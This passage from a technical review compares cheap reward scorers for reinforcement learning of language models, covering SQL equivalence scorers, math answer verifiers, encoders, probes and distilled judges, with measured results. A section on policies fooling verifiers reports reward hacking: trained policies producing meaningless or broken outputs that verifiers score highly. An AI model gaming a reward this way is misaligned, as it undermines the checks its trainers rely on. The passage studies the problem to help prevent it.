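| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | – | 35.52% | 45.38% |
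| Syntax-tree matching | 82.81% | 80.38% | 36.24% | 46.60% |
| Operator-tree matching | 84.42% | 83.57% | 38.77% | 48.31% |
| Learned reward model | 89.24% | 84.77% | 37.81% | 45.11% |
| Execution | 96.37% | 92.67% | 41.25% | 49.16% |
| Graph scorer | 97.62% | 94.14% | 41.90% | 49.29% |

The execution reward and the graph scorer are nearly tied. With the 6.7B policy, the graph scorer led by eight questions on Spider and trailed by eight on BIRD. Its average across the two benchmarks is slightly higher only because Spider has fewer questions, so each one counts for more. With the 1.3B policy, it led by 25 questions on Spider and trailed by 17 on BIRD.

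Differences this small could easily come from chance. Rai and colleagues compared two versions of an execution reward three times, changing only the random seed. On their own test questions, the second version scored 3.7 points lower than the first, then 1.2 points higher, then 7.2 points lower. Weng and colleagues report only one result for each setting.

They did repeat the comparison with other models, though, training Qwen2.5-Coder at 7 and 14 billion parameters with both PPO and GRPO. The graph scorer beat execution in all four comparisons, by 0.6 to 1.8 points on average, and led on both Spider and BIRD each time. Together, the results are good evidence that the graph scorer trains policies about as well as execution does, and weaker evidence that it trains better ones.

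A tie is roughly what one would expect from two rewards that rarely disagree. Weng and colleagues found that the graph scorer's AUC against execution results stayed above 97.6% during PPO training. Rai and colleagues likewise say that their stricter reward brought no improvement because it differed from the ordinary one on only 5% to 7% of rollouts.

The learned reward model, a neural network with more than a billion parameters, had a higher AUC on labelled pairs than operator-tree matching, a fixed program that uses no GPU memory. But the reward model trained a weaker policy at both sizes. At 6.7B, it left the policy slightly worse than before reinforcement learning, at 45.11% compared with 45.38%. The policy may have found queries that the reward model overrated, which a test on fixed pairs would not reveal.

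### What made the small scorer work

Every training question came with a reference query, so the scorer only had to judge whether two queries do the same thing, without understanding the question or working out the answer. This is at most part of the explanation, because the reward model also had the reference query in its prompt.

The graph scorer also benefits from SQL being a formal language with a limited set of operations. This lets Calcite remove many differences in wording before the queries reach the network, whereas the reward model has to learn from examples which differences matter. Zhan and colleagues measured the benefit in an earlier version of the scorer. On pairs made by rewriting queries, the network's AUC was 57.9% with syntax trees and 79.8% with operator trees. Adding the extra links and information about each node's position raised it to 84.8%. GPT-4, prompted to judge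 whether the queries were equivalent, reached 75.7%.

Queries written by language models tend to resemble the reference query. On these queries, syntax trees alone reached 90.5% and the full scorer reached 94.3%. The operator trees therefore help most when a correct query looks different from the reference.

Even so, policies trained with the earlier scorer were worse than those trained with execution. Weng and colleagues examined cases where its scores disagreed with execution results, identified seven kinds of change that it handled badly, and generated 3,397 new training pairs to cover them, compared with 17,664 in the original set.

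| Change to the query | Pairs added | Still equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| Different comparison symbol, such as >= for > | 1,094 | No |
| Missing column | 838 | No |
| AND and OR swapped | 566 | No |
| Misspelled column name | 422 | No |
| Wrong table | 276 | No |
| IN list rewritten with OR | 137 | Yes |
| Wrong column | 64 | No |

Nearly all the additions are small edits that make a query wrong. A similarity-based scorer has trouble catching them because changing one symbol barely changes the graph. They also matter more in training than in evaluation, since a policy that gets high scores for such mistakes will learn to make them more often. A team replacing execution with a small scorer will therefore probably still need execution during development to find the scorer's errors.

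The reference queries can be wrong too. According to *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), an independent check of 498 BIRD evaluation questions led to corrections in 161. If a reference query is wrong, both execution and the graph scorer penalise correct answers, so switching between them doesn't help.

### A new dataset and combined rewards

The graph scorer was trained only on pairs based on Spider. To test whether it would work on other data, Weng and colleagues used it, without retraining it, to train the 1.3B policy on BIRD questions. The policy averaged 34.73%, compared with 34.28% when trained with the execution reward and 33.40% with the reward model. On the BIRD test questions alone, the execution reward did better, with 15.84% against 15.58%, a difference of four questions. The scorer therefore also worked on unfamiliar databases,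 though both datasets are public benchmarks in the same query language.

With the 1.3B policy, execution plus operator-tree matching averaged 43.53%, better than either the graph scorer or execution alone. Execution plus the graph scorer averaged 42.38%. Weng and colleagues suggest that tree matching adds partial credit for the correct parts of a query, while the other two rewards score the query as a whole. With the 6.7B policy, execution plus tree matching averaged 49.04%, slightly less than execution alone. The combination also saves none of the time spent on execution.

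The highest 1.3B result, 45.32%, came from training the policy to build queries from named intermediate steps. After each step, an additional reward measured how much of the reference query's operator tree the policy had covered so far. Most of the improvement came from the supervised examples that taught the policy this style. With those examples and the graph scorer but without the additional reward, the average was 44.49%.

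### From scoring time to training time

It is unclear how much parallel execution affected the 1.088-second figure. Weng and colleagues note that a CPU can run many queries at once and that execution was still slower, but they don't report how many ran together. If 1.088 seconds is the time one query takes, running 12 at a time would match the reward model's throughput, and running 47 would match the graph scorer's. The server had 128 CPU cores. If the figure already averages over parallel queries, adding more would help less. The learned scorers can also run in parallel, with a copy on each GPU.

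A few slow queries could account for much of the average. *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) describes a training setup that stops any query still running after 60 seconds. With that limit, if one query in 60 ran until it was stopped, the average would be at least 1 second even if the others finished instantly. In that case, a shorter limit might save more time than a new scorer. Query time also depends on the database. *Diff-SQL* (2026), which trains models to make queries faster, runs some of its training queries on scaled-down databases and keeps the full-size ones for the final evaluation.

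The measurements cover scoring time but not the time a whole training step takes. If scoring is a small part of the step, even a scorer 47 times faster would speed up training only slightly. For a batch of 32 queries scored one after another, execution would take 35 seconds, the reward model 3 seconds and the graph scorer 0.7 seconds. Running all 32 at once would shorten the execution time, and *LASER* (2026), a method for rewriting slow queries, avoids much of the delay by running the database while the policy generates.

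The study also leaves open whether a larger reward model would have trained a better SQL policy. The learned model had 1.35 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. But the weights of an 8B model alone would take nearly 200 times the graph scorer's total memory.

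## Checking answers against a known solution

Many mathematics and science problems come with a reference answer, so the reward function only has to check whether the policy's final answer is equivalent. A program with fixed rules can usually do this, and a small language model can handle many of the cases where the rules fail. Both methods need a known correct answer, so they don't suit open-ended tasks such as writing an essay.

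### Extracting and comparing the answer

The prompt includes an instruction for the policy to box its final answer with a command from LaTeX, the standard notation for typing formulas. A rule-based checker finds the last box in the rollout and compares its contents with the reference answer. Simple checkers mostly compare the text. Others, such as Hugging Face's Math-Verify, turn both answers into symbolic expressions and test whether they are equal, so 1/2 matches 0.5 and 2(x + 1) matches 2x + 2.

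Checking an answer against a known solution takes very little computation because the checker ignores the reasoning and compares two short expressions on a CPU. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* that most answers in DeepScaleR, a widely used set of competition problems, have fewer than ten tokens. In the RollPacker measurements, rule-based scoring took only 5% of the mathematics step.

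The main weakness of rule-based checkers is that they reject some correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three common checkers on answers from a 32B reasoning model, using GPT-4o to determine which answers were correct. Precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, was at least 98%. The table shows recall, the share of correct answers that each checker accepted.

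| Checker | Method | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| veRL | Mostly text matching | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | Interprets formulas | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | Interprets formulas | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

Recall was also lower for answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that only strong models solve the harder problems, whose answers are more difficult for rules to check.

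### A correct answer in the wrong form

One of Huang and colleagues' examples gives two acute angles, α and β, with sin α = √5/5 and sin(α − β) = −√10/10, and asks for β. The solution is:

sin β = sin α cos(α − β) − cos α sin(α − β) = (1/√5)(3/√10) + (2/√5)(1/√10) = 1/√2

The angle β is 45°, or π/4 radians. The reference answer was π/4, but the rule-based checker rejected the model's answer of 45° because it compared 45 with π/4 (about 0.785) without converting the units.

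Suppose two of eight rollouts answer π/4, two answer 45° and four are wrong. With accurate scores, GRPO would give the four correct rollouts an advantage of +1 and the others −1. With the rules' scores, the two π/4 rollouts get +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, so the update makes the correct 45° answers less likely.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, list many other forms that rules can reject:

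| Reference answer | Model's answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 1000 | Power worked out |
| (−∞, −5) | k < −5 | Interval written as an inequality |
| 16, 3, 1, 1 | w=16, d=3, a=1, b=1 | Variables named |
| Any odd number of participants | odd | Shorter wording |
| 600/7 | 85.71 | Rounded decimal |

The last row is debatable, because a problem may require an exact answer. Whether two answers match can depend on the question, so a verifier may need the question as input along with the answers. For example, x(x + 1) equals x² + x, but it is wrong if the task is to expand the expression.

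Xu and colleagues measured how often rules reject correct answers by generating four answers to each of about 250,000 problems in the Big-Math dataset. The rules rejected 226,000 answers that had a properly boxed result, and two large language models agreed that 87,000 of these were correct. That is 38.5% of the rejected answers, not of all correct answers. With about a million answers in total, the figures imply that the rules' recall, the share of all correct answers they accepted, was at most about 90%, which is close to Huang and colleagues' results.

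These errors waste the most computation early in training, when few rollouts are correct. In Xu and colleagues' GRPO runs on hard problems, the rules marked every rollout wrong for 50% of prompts, and the language models did so for 35%. About 15% of prompts therefore contributed nothing to the update only because the rules rejected every correct answer.

### Small models that compare answers

A verifier model receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and returns a verdict. TinyV has 1.5 billion parameters and outputs only "True" or "False". Xu and colleagues trained it on 159,000 examples, half correct answers and half wrong ones. The general-verifier model, from the General-Reasoner project, is the same size but writes out its reasoning before the verdict.

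*CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes three models, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, that label a response correct, incorrect or invalid. Invalid responses include those that are cut off or repeat themselves endlessly. On the paper's own benchmark, which counts invalid responses as incorrect, the three models were 85.0%, 87.5% and 90.8% accurate, compared with 81.1% for GPT-4.1. The benchmark favours CompassVerifier somewhat, because the models' training data came from the same collection process.

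*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides a more independent comparison. Its standard test has 2,000 answers, half of them correct, and its hard test has 1,000 answers on which five general-purpose models split three to two. The memory column assumes 2 bytes per parameter.

| Verifier | Memory for weights | Standard test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | None | 67.0% | 76.0% |
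| xVerify-0.5B | 1 GB | 82.5% | 78.1% |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 6 GB | 90.0% | 84.6% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 14 GB | 91.8% | 85.9% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 64 GB | 92.6% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (general-purpose) | 8 GB | 92.0% | 72.4% |

xVerify is another family of small models trained to give a verdict without writing out any reasoning. Going from CompassVerifier-3B to the 32B version takes more than ten times the memory and adds only about 3 points on each test. The hard-test scores are less impressive than they look, because 709 of the 1,000 answers are wrong and a verifier that rejected everything would score 70.9%. The test also puts general-purpose models at a disadvantage, since it consists of answers that such models disagreed about.

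A verifier can be more accurate overall and still reject many more correct answers. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the other benchmark of that name, contains 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. On the mathematics questions, xVerify-9B was more accurate than the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B (83.0% against 78.2%), but it accepted only 54% of the correct answers, compared with 92% for Qwen2.5-7B. In training, xVerify-9B would therefore fail to reward many correct answers, while Qwen2.5-7B would more often reward wrong ones.

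Input length can affect a verifier's scoring time more than model size does. TinyV processes only the question, the reference answer and the response's boxed answer. If that comes to 400 tokens with instructions, scoring 1,024 rollouts takes about 3 seconds of GPU time at the speed assumed in the earlier examples. CompassVerifier can process the whole response, and responses in Li and colleagues' benchmark average 4,553 tokens. At 5,000 tokens per input, the 7B version would take about 179 seconds, because it has 4.7 times as many parameters as TinyV and processes 12.5 times as much text.

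Training with TinyV took 18.71 hours, compared with 53.73 hours for a version that writes an analysis before its verdict. Xu and colleagues found that the two trained similarly good policies, so they kept the version without reasoning.

### Running the rules first

Since rules rarely accept a wrong answer, a training program can run them first and send only the rejected answers to the model. If a share p of rollouts is correct, the rules have recall R, and they accept no wrong answers, then

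share sent to the model = 1 − pR

The next table assumes 1,024 rollouts and a recall of 90%. Without the rules, the 7B verifier would need 179 seconds.

| Correct rollouts | Model calls | Calls avoided | GPU time, 7B verifier reading full responses | Share of rejected answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 840 | 18% | 147 s | 2% |
| 50% | 563 | 45% | 99 s | 9% |
| 80% | 287 | 72% | 50 s | 29% |

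Running the rules first saves little on hard problems or early in training, because most answers are wrong and still go to the verifier model. As the policy improves, the verifier receives fewer answers, and a larger share of them are correct. This order doesn't reduce the memory the verifier needs during scoring.

It can also make scoring more accurate. If the model accepts a share r of the correct answers that the rules reject, then

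combined recall = R + (1 − R) × r

On the DeepScaleR problems, Huang and colleagues' rules accepted 93.5% of correct answers. A 1.5B reasoning model with no special training accepted half of the correct answers the rules had missed, so together they would accept about 97% (93.5% + 6.5% × 0.5). Used alone, the model accepted only 77%, partly because it overcomplicated easy cases.

The extra training time depends on how much text the checking model generates. TinyV added 6% to the time per step. Huang and colleagues' reasoning model, which is about the same size, added 25.7% to training time, though the two training setups also differed in other ways.

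### What better checking does for the policy

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 problems chosen because the rules had rejected correct answers to them. The model averaged 54.5% on four tests when trained with TinyV and 51.8% when trained with rules alone. Nearly all of the gain came from a test they had built from questions whose answers are hard for rules to check, which is the kind of problem TinyV was designed for. On that test, the score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. On the other three, the average was 49.7% with TinyV and 49.5% with rules alone.

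Huang and colleagues trained the same base model on DeepScaleR without selecting for problems that the rules misgrade. Adding the 1.5B reasoning model raised the average on six mathematics tests from 55.0% to 57.3%. Longer training with rules alone did not reach the same average, so the improvement seems worth the 25.7% increase in training time.

Liu and colleagues report a much larger effect with Qwen3-4B-Base. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the policy scored 8.9% when trained with Math-Verify and 21.2% when trained with CompassVerifier-7B. Math-Verify's rules may not be the main reason for the 8.9% score, because Aggarwal and colleagues reached 23.0% with the same base model and Math-Verify, though they used different training problems and settings. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, training with the 32B verifier instead of the 7B one did not improve the AIME score,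 and it raised the score on an easier test by only about 1 point.

Much of the variation between studies comes from how hard the answers are to check. Aggarwal and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B-Base with three verifiers on two sets of problems. DeepScaleR mostly has short numerical answers. The Principia Collection has 248,748 graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. The largest verifier was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. The table gives average scores on eight tests, on which the untrained model averaged 13.31%.

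| Training problems | Math-Verify | general-verifier (1.5B) | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 28.67% | 29.93% | 30.45% |
| Principia Collection | 16.30% | 9.54% | 31.80% |

On DeepScaleR, checking answers with a very large model instead of rules, which take almost no compute, raised the score by less than 2 points. On the Principia problems, the same change nearly doubled the score, while training with general-verifier left the policy worse than it was before training.

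Rules often fail on these answers for trivial reasons. In one case, they treated the policy's answer, −4in, as different from the reference, −4ni. Aggarwal and colleagues also compared verifiers with human labels on 168 answers, all of them ones on which Math-Verify had disagreed with OpenAI's o3 model. Math-Verify agreed with the labels only 6% of the time, but this selection means the figure greatly understates its usual accuracy. General-verifier agreed 82.7% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 95.2%.

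These results don't show that such problems require a 120B verifier. Qwen3-4B agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, but Aggarwal and colleagues didn't use it to train a policy. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote the Principia problems and supplied their reference answers by majority vote, which may have given it an advantage as a verifier. It uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, but its weights would take about 60 GB of memory even at 4 bits per weight.

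Aggarwal and colleagues conclude from the general-verifier result that a slightly imperfect verifier can do serious damage. Another possible explanation is that the policy learned to produce wrong answers that general-verifier accepted. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 12.5% to 0.4%, which looks more like a collapse than slow learning.

### When the policy learns to fool the verifier

Huang and colleagues observed such a collapse directly. They fine-tuned their 1.5B reasoning model on about 20,000 examples of answer checking. On answers that the rules rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But the policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier scored 55.6% on the six mathematics tests, compared with 57.3% for the policy trained with the original.

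To find out why, they had GPT-4o score samples of the policy's answers throughout training. After about 450 iterations, the verifier's rewards rose sharply, and GPT-4o's scores later fell. The policy had found outputs that the verifier accepted even though they didn't answer the question. Running the rules first doesn't prevent this, because every answer the rules reject still goes to the verifier.

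The same thing happened on two other sets of problems. The table gives the best result from each run. The first two rows show the average on the six mathematics tests, and the last row shows the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Training problems | Rules only | Rules, then general-verifier | Rules, then fine-tuned 1.5B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 55.0% | 57.0% | 55.6% |
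| Skywork-OR1 | 58.7% | 60.6% | 55.5% |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 41.4% | 45.0% | 35.9% |

General-verifier was more accurate on fixed data than the fine-tuned model and improved the policy in all three cases, so higher accuracy doesn't always make a verifier easier to fool. But general-verifier often accepted deliberately meaningless answers in separate tests, so higher accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness either. Larger general-purpose models were usually harder to fool, though size alone didn't ensure robustness. A 72B model specialised in mathematics accepted 12.0% of the meaningless answers on average, compared with 1.2% for an ordinary model of the same size.

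Verifiers that give a verdict without reasoning did much better. xVerify-3B accepted almost none of the meaningless answers, and Huang and colleagues used it to train a policy on DeepScaleR. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and the policy reached 21.7% on AIME 2024 without collapsing late in training. They suggest that a misleading answer can influence a verifier's written reasoning, and that a direct verdict leaves less room for this. The evidence comes from one training run, but it favours verifiers that skip the reasoning, which also need less compute.

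Yan and colleagues found a closer link between accuracy and policy quality. When they trained a 3B policy with several verifiers, those that scored well on their benchmark improved the policy more, and weak ones could make it worse. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding, because the language models that Yan and colleagues compared ranged from 61% to 95% accuracy on the standard test, and differences that large can matter more than differences in robustness. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning changed accuracy much less.

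CompassVerifier's "invalid" label for broken or repetitive responses is another possible defence. Liu and colleagues argue that these responses need separate treatment because policies can exploit them for reward. A training team can also repeat Huang and colleagues' check with a stronger model. Huang and colleagues scored 1,000 answers at each checkpoint, about an eighth of the 8,192 rollouts in a single training step, so the check adds little compute to a run.

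## Small scorers for open-ended answers

The usual scorer for open-ended answers, such as explanations or advice, is a large generative judge, but there are several cheaper options. An encoder can compare an answer's meaning with that of a reference or predict which of two answers people would prefer. A probe calculates a score from a frozen model's activations, and a distilled judge imitates a larger one. With a method called FLIP, a small model guesses the prompt from the answer. These scorers differ in what a team has to supply:

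| Scorer | Writes text when scoring | Needed for every prompt | Needed once, in the studies below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, compared with a reference | No | Reference answer | Nothing beyond a pretrained encoder |
| Encoder, predicting preference | No | Nothing | Labelled pairs of answers |
| Probe, one criterion at a time | No | List of criteria | 500 answers labelled by a large model |
| Probe, five fixed qualities | No | Nothing | 95,017 preference pairs and about 20,000 answers rated by large models |
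| Distilled judge | Yes | List of requirements | 130,000 judgements by a larger model |
| FLIP | Yes | Nothing | Nothing |

### Encoders

Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, trained an 8B model to explain the answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions. Tutors had written a reference explanation for each question. A 600-million-parameter model turns every explanation into a vector, and the reward depends on the cosine similarity between vectors, which measures how closely they point in the same direction:

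reward = 4 × (similarity to the reference − similarity to an average explanation)

The score subtracts one similarity from the other because explanations of exam questions all resemble one another, so even a poor one is quite similar to the reference. Multiplying the difference by 4 spreads the scores over roughly 0 to 1. For example, an explanation with similarities of 0.85 and 0.65 scores 0.8. The training program also gives up to one point each for the right multiple-choice answer, the right format and a non-empty reasoning section.

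Pappone and colleagues say this scorer is orders of magnitude faster than a language-model judge. That is plausible, since processing a 500-token explanation takes about 0.6 trillion operations, or 1.5 milliseconds at the speed assumed in the earlier examples. The reference vectors can stay the same throughout training.

Three other language models compared, in pairs, the explanations from policies trained with GRPO on different rewards. The encoder's policy had an Elo rating of 1,554, compared with 1,507 for a reward based on word overlap, 1,481 for a language-model judge and 1,467 for the baseline model. The encoder's lead over the judge means its policy would win about 60% of comparisons between the two. In a related comparison, all three rewards led to nearly the same answer accuracy (58.0% or 58.1%), so the encoder seems to have improved the explanations but not the answers. The evaluators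 had no part in the encoder's reward, but they were all language models, and students might not share their preferences. Similarity scoring also shares a weakness with the SQL graph scorer, because a missing "not" can make an explanation wrong while barely changing its vector.

An encoder can also predict preference without a reference answer. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) fine-tuned 150-million- and 400-million-parameter versions of the encoder ModernBERT. The input contains the task and both answers, and ends with a statement with a blank, which the encoder fills in to indicate the better answer. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

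| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M, one specialist per category | 73.5% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 400M, one specialist per category | 78.8% | 91.2% | 89.3% | 86.4% |
| 400M, one model for everything | 71.0% | 76.7% | 79.2% | 75.6% |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70B | 89.7% | 90.6% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

A 400M specialist's weights take 0.8 GB at 16 bits, compared with 140 GB for the 70B model. But the accuracy comparison favours the encoders, because they were given both answers at once, which the official RewardBench procedure doesn't allow. The training program would also have to send each prompt to the right specialist, since a single model for all categories was 11 points less accurate.

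Comparing pairs also uses up much of the compute saving under GRPO. A group of eight rollouts requires 28 comparisons, so the encoder processes 56 answers instead of eight. With seven times as much text, the 400M encoder does about as much arithmetic as a 2.8B scalar model. Pan tested accuracy on fixed pairs and trained no policies, so it is unknown whether these encoders would remain reliable as rewards during training.

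### A probe for each criterion

A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. For a physics question about the time between molecular collisions, one criterion might require the right formula and another the right kind of average speed. The answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets:

score = sum of (weight × probability that the criterion is met) / sum of weights

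Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, obtain these probabilities from a probe:

1. A frozen language model reads the question, the answer and one criterion, followed by a request to decide whether the answer meets the criterion.
2. The program takes the activations at the last token from one of the model's layers.
3. A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability.
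4. The program repeats this for each criterion and combines the probabilities using the formula above.

Training adjusts only the classifier, using yes-or-no labels from GPT-4o. Xie and colleagues compared the probe with two other ways of getting a verdict from the same model: letting it write one, and comparing the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. The table shows agreement with GPT-4o on science questions, measured by macro-F1, which averages performance on met and unmet criteria and has a maximum of 1.

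| Model | Written verdict | Yes/No probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The 1.7B model's written verdicts were mostly too lenient. In one example, an answer said only that stars fuse hydrogen into helium, but the criterion also required an explanation of how mass becomes energy. The written verdict accepted the answer, while the probe rejected it.

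Part of the probe's advantage comes from its training on GPT-4o's labels, since the judge was not trained on them. Fine-tuning the 1.7B model on such labels raised the score of its written verdicts to 0.708, still well below the probe's. The probe's score fell from 0.835 to 0.741 when Xie and colleagues added answers from two other model families to the test. This lower accuracy on unfamiliar writing matters in reinforcement learning because the policy's writing changes as it trains.

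### The probe against an 8B judge

Xie and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on science questions, changing only the scorer. Each step used eight questions with four answers each. After 800 steps, they compared the policies by having GPT-4o score their answers to 100 held-out questions.

| Scorer used in training | Rubric score | 95% confidence interval | Total judge time |
|---|---|---|---|
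| None (untrained policy) | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 | – |
| 0.6B probe | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 | Not given |
| 1.7B probe | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 | 8,390 s |
| 4B probe | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 | Not given |
| 8B probe | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 | Not given |
| 8B generative judge | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 | 89,912 s |

The policy trained with the 1.7B probe scored higher than the one trained with the 8B judge, but their intervals overlap. The intervals also cover only variation from the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs. The result is therefore better evidence that the probe matched the judge than that it did better.

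GPT-4o both labelled the probe's training data and graded the policies, which favours the probe over a judge that never learned GPT-4o's preferences. Two other tests did not rely on GPT-4o's grades. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the probe's policy to the untrained one on 72 of 100 questions and the untrained one on 6. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, whose multiple-choice questions have known answers, rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. These tests show that training with the probe improved the policy, but not whether the probe was a better scorer than the 8B judge, because neither test included the policy trained with that judge.

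The 8B probe was the most accurate on fixed answers but trained the worst policy. In eight groups of answers from the end of its run, Xie and colleagues found that the probe had scored every answer above 0.95, with an average standard deviation of 0.0005 within groups. GRPO would have scaled these differences up into full-sized updates. One of the policy's answers repeated fragments of chat formatting, and GPT-4o scored it zero.

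The 1.7B probe may have been heading the same way. It gave its own policy's answers an average of 0.911 in the saved groups, while GPT-4o gave an average of 0.643 on the reserved questions. For the 8B judge, the corresponding figures were 0.706 and 0.594. The comparison is loose because the questions differ, but it suggests that the probe's scores had become too high and that much longer training could have changed the ranking.

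### Judge time, training time and label cost

Judge time fell by a factor of 10.7, but total run time fell only from 11 hours 12 minutes to 8 hours 52 minutes, a speedup of 1.26 times. Judge time is the sum over all calls, including those that ran at the same time, so the 8B judge could use 25 hours in an 11-hour run. The other parts of each step also took time in both runs.

Cutting judge time by 81,522 seconds shortened the run by 8,409 seconds, roughly as if ten calls had run at once. At that ratio, the 8B judge's calls accounted for about 2.6 hours of the run, or 23%. Even an instant scorer would have made training only 1.30 times faster, so the probe achieved most of the possible gain.

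In a separate measurement on 50 answers with 385 criteria in total, the probe took 0.08 seconds per criterion and the judge took 1.28. The judge therefore took 15.8 times as long, although it has only 4.7 times as many parameters. It also has to write its verdict, which probably explains much of the difference.

GPT-4o labelled 500 answers against 3,766 criteria for the probe, at a total cost of about $2.43. At the same price per answer, scoring all 25,600 rollouts in the run with GPT-4o would have cost about $124. A team would pay that again for every new run, whereas it can reuse the probe for free as long as the rubrics and subject stay similar.

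Fewer labels may be enough. In tests on fixed answers, a probe trained on 100 questions reached 0.805, compared with 0.834 for one trained on 1,000. Probes are less accurate on subjects they weren't trained on. A probe trained on science reached 0.718 on medical questions, compared with 0.782 for one trained on medical labels. Labels are cheap enough that it makes sense to buy new ones for each subject. It may also make sense to label some of the policy's latest answers during training, to detect inflated scores like those from the 8B probe.

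### Reading the answer once

Scoring each criterion separately means processing the same answer once per criterion. If a question and answer take 1,200 tokens and a rubric has eight criteria of 50 tokens each, the eight passes process 10,000 tokens in total, which takes a 1.7B probe about 34 trillion operations. An 8B scalar model is nearly five times larger but needs only about 19 trillion, because it processes the question and answer once. The probe therefore does more arithmetic unless it can reuse the computation for the question and answer across criteria.

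A scorer can keep the key-value cache for the question and answer and process only each new criterion. This reduces the total to 1,600 tokens, or 5.4 trillion operations. It works only if the criterion comes after the answer in the prompt, as it does in Xie and colleagues' probe prompt. Their 8B judge's prompt puts the criterion before the answer, so a cache could avoid reprocessing only the question and the opening instructions.

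Multi-Head ProbeRM, the probe-based scorer from the earlier timing comparison, avoids the problem by using the same five qualities for every prompt: accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context. Wang and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They fine-tuned Qwen3 as a scalar reward model on 95,017 preference pairs, using LoRA, and then froze it.
2. Two large models, GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash, rated answers from 1 to 5 on each quality, and the team averaged their ratings.
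3. Five linear probes learned to predict these averages for 18,800 answers from the frozen model's activations in six layers.
4. The reward is the mean of the five predictions.

The large models and the written criteria are needed only during development. In use, the scorer reads each prompt and answer once, and the five probes add almost no computation.

On the four test sets, the 8B version of ProbeRM was 3.4 points more accurate on average than Skywork-8B (68.1%) and took about 11% longer. The 4B version averaged 66.0% and took 25% less time than Skywork-8B. On the educational pairs labelled by teachers, the 8B version scored 64.4%, the 4B version 61.5% and Skywork-8B 56.5%. The best general-purpose judge tested on that set, GLM5.3-flash, scored 60.1%. ProbeRM's training did not use the teachers' choices, so this is a fairly independent test of its accuracy.

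Most of the improvement came from the large models' ratings. The 8B scalar model from step 1 averaged only 62.5%. A single probe trained to predict the mean rating reached 67.0%, so using five separate probes added just 1.1 points. Probes on the original Qwen3-8B, without fine-tuning on preference pairs, still reached 66.0%. A team with a small budget could therefore skip the first step and lose about 2 points.

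ProbeRM could still be a poor reward for factual accuracy. Wang and colleagues took 200 good answers and damaged one quality at a time. Adding factual errors lowered the 4B version's overall reward by an average of 0.10 points, while making the answers unclear lowered it by 0.73. The edits may not have been equally severe, but a policy trained with this reward might gain much more by writing clearly than by getting its facts right. Wang and colleagues didn't train a policy to test this.

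### Distilling a large judge

Some requirements are hard to reduce to a probe or a similarity score. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, trained models to follow instructions with an average of 6.2 requirements each, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a formal style. Their reward, VerIF, is the average of two scores:

- A program gives 1 if the answer meets all the requirements that code can check, such as length and keywords, and 0 otherwise.
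- A reasoning model gives 1 if the answer meets all the other requirements, such as style and content, and 0 otherwise.

The reasoning model checks all the requirements in a single judgement, so it reads the answer only once. However, it can't give partial credit and has to keep track of several requirements as it reasons.

Peng and colleagues first scored answers with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H800 GPUs. Scoring a batch of 512 rollouts, 16 for each of 32 prompts, took about 180 seconds, roughly 80% of the step. To reduce the scoring time, they had QwQ-32B write step-by-step judgements of about 130,000 answers from six models, then fine-tuned a 7B reasoning model to reproduce the judgements. The resulting model, IF-Verifier-7B, ran on one H800 and scored a batch in about 120 seconds.

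| Verifier | GPUs | Time per batch | GPU-seconds per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 8 | 180 s | 2.81 |
| IF-Verifier-7B | 1 | 120 s | 0.23 |

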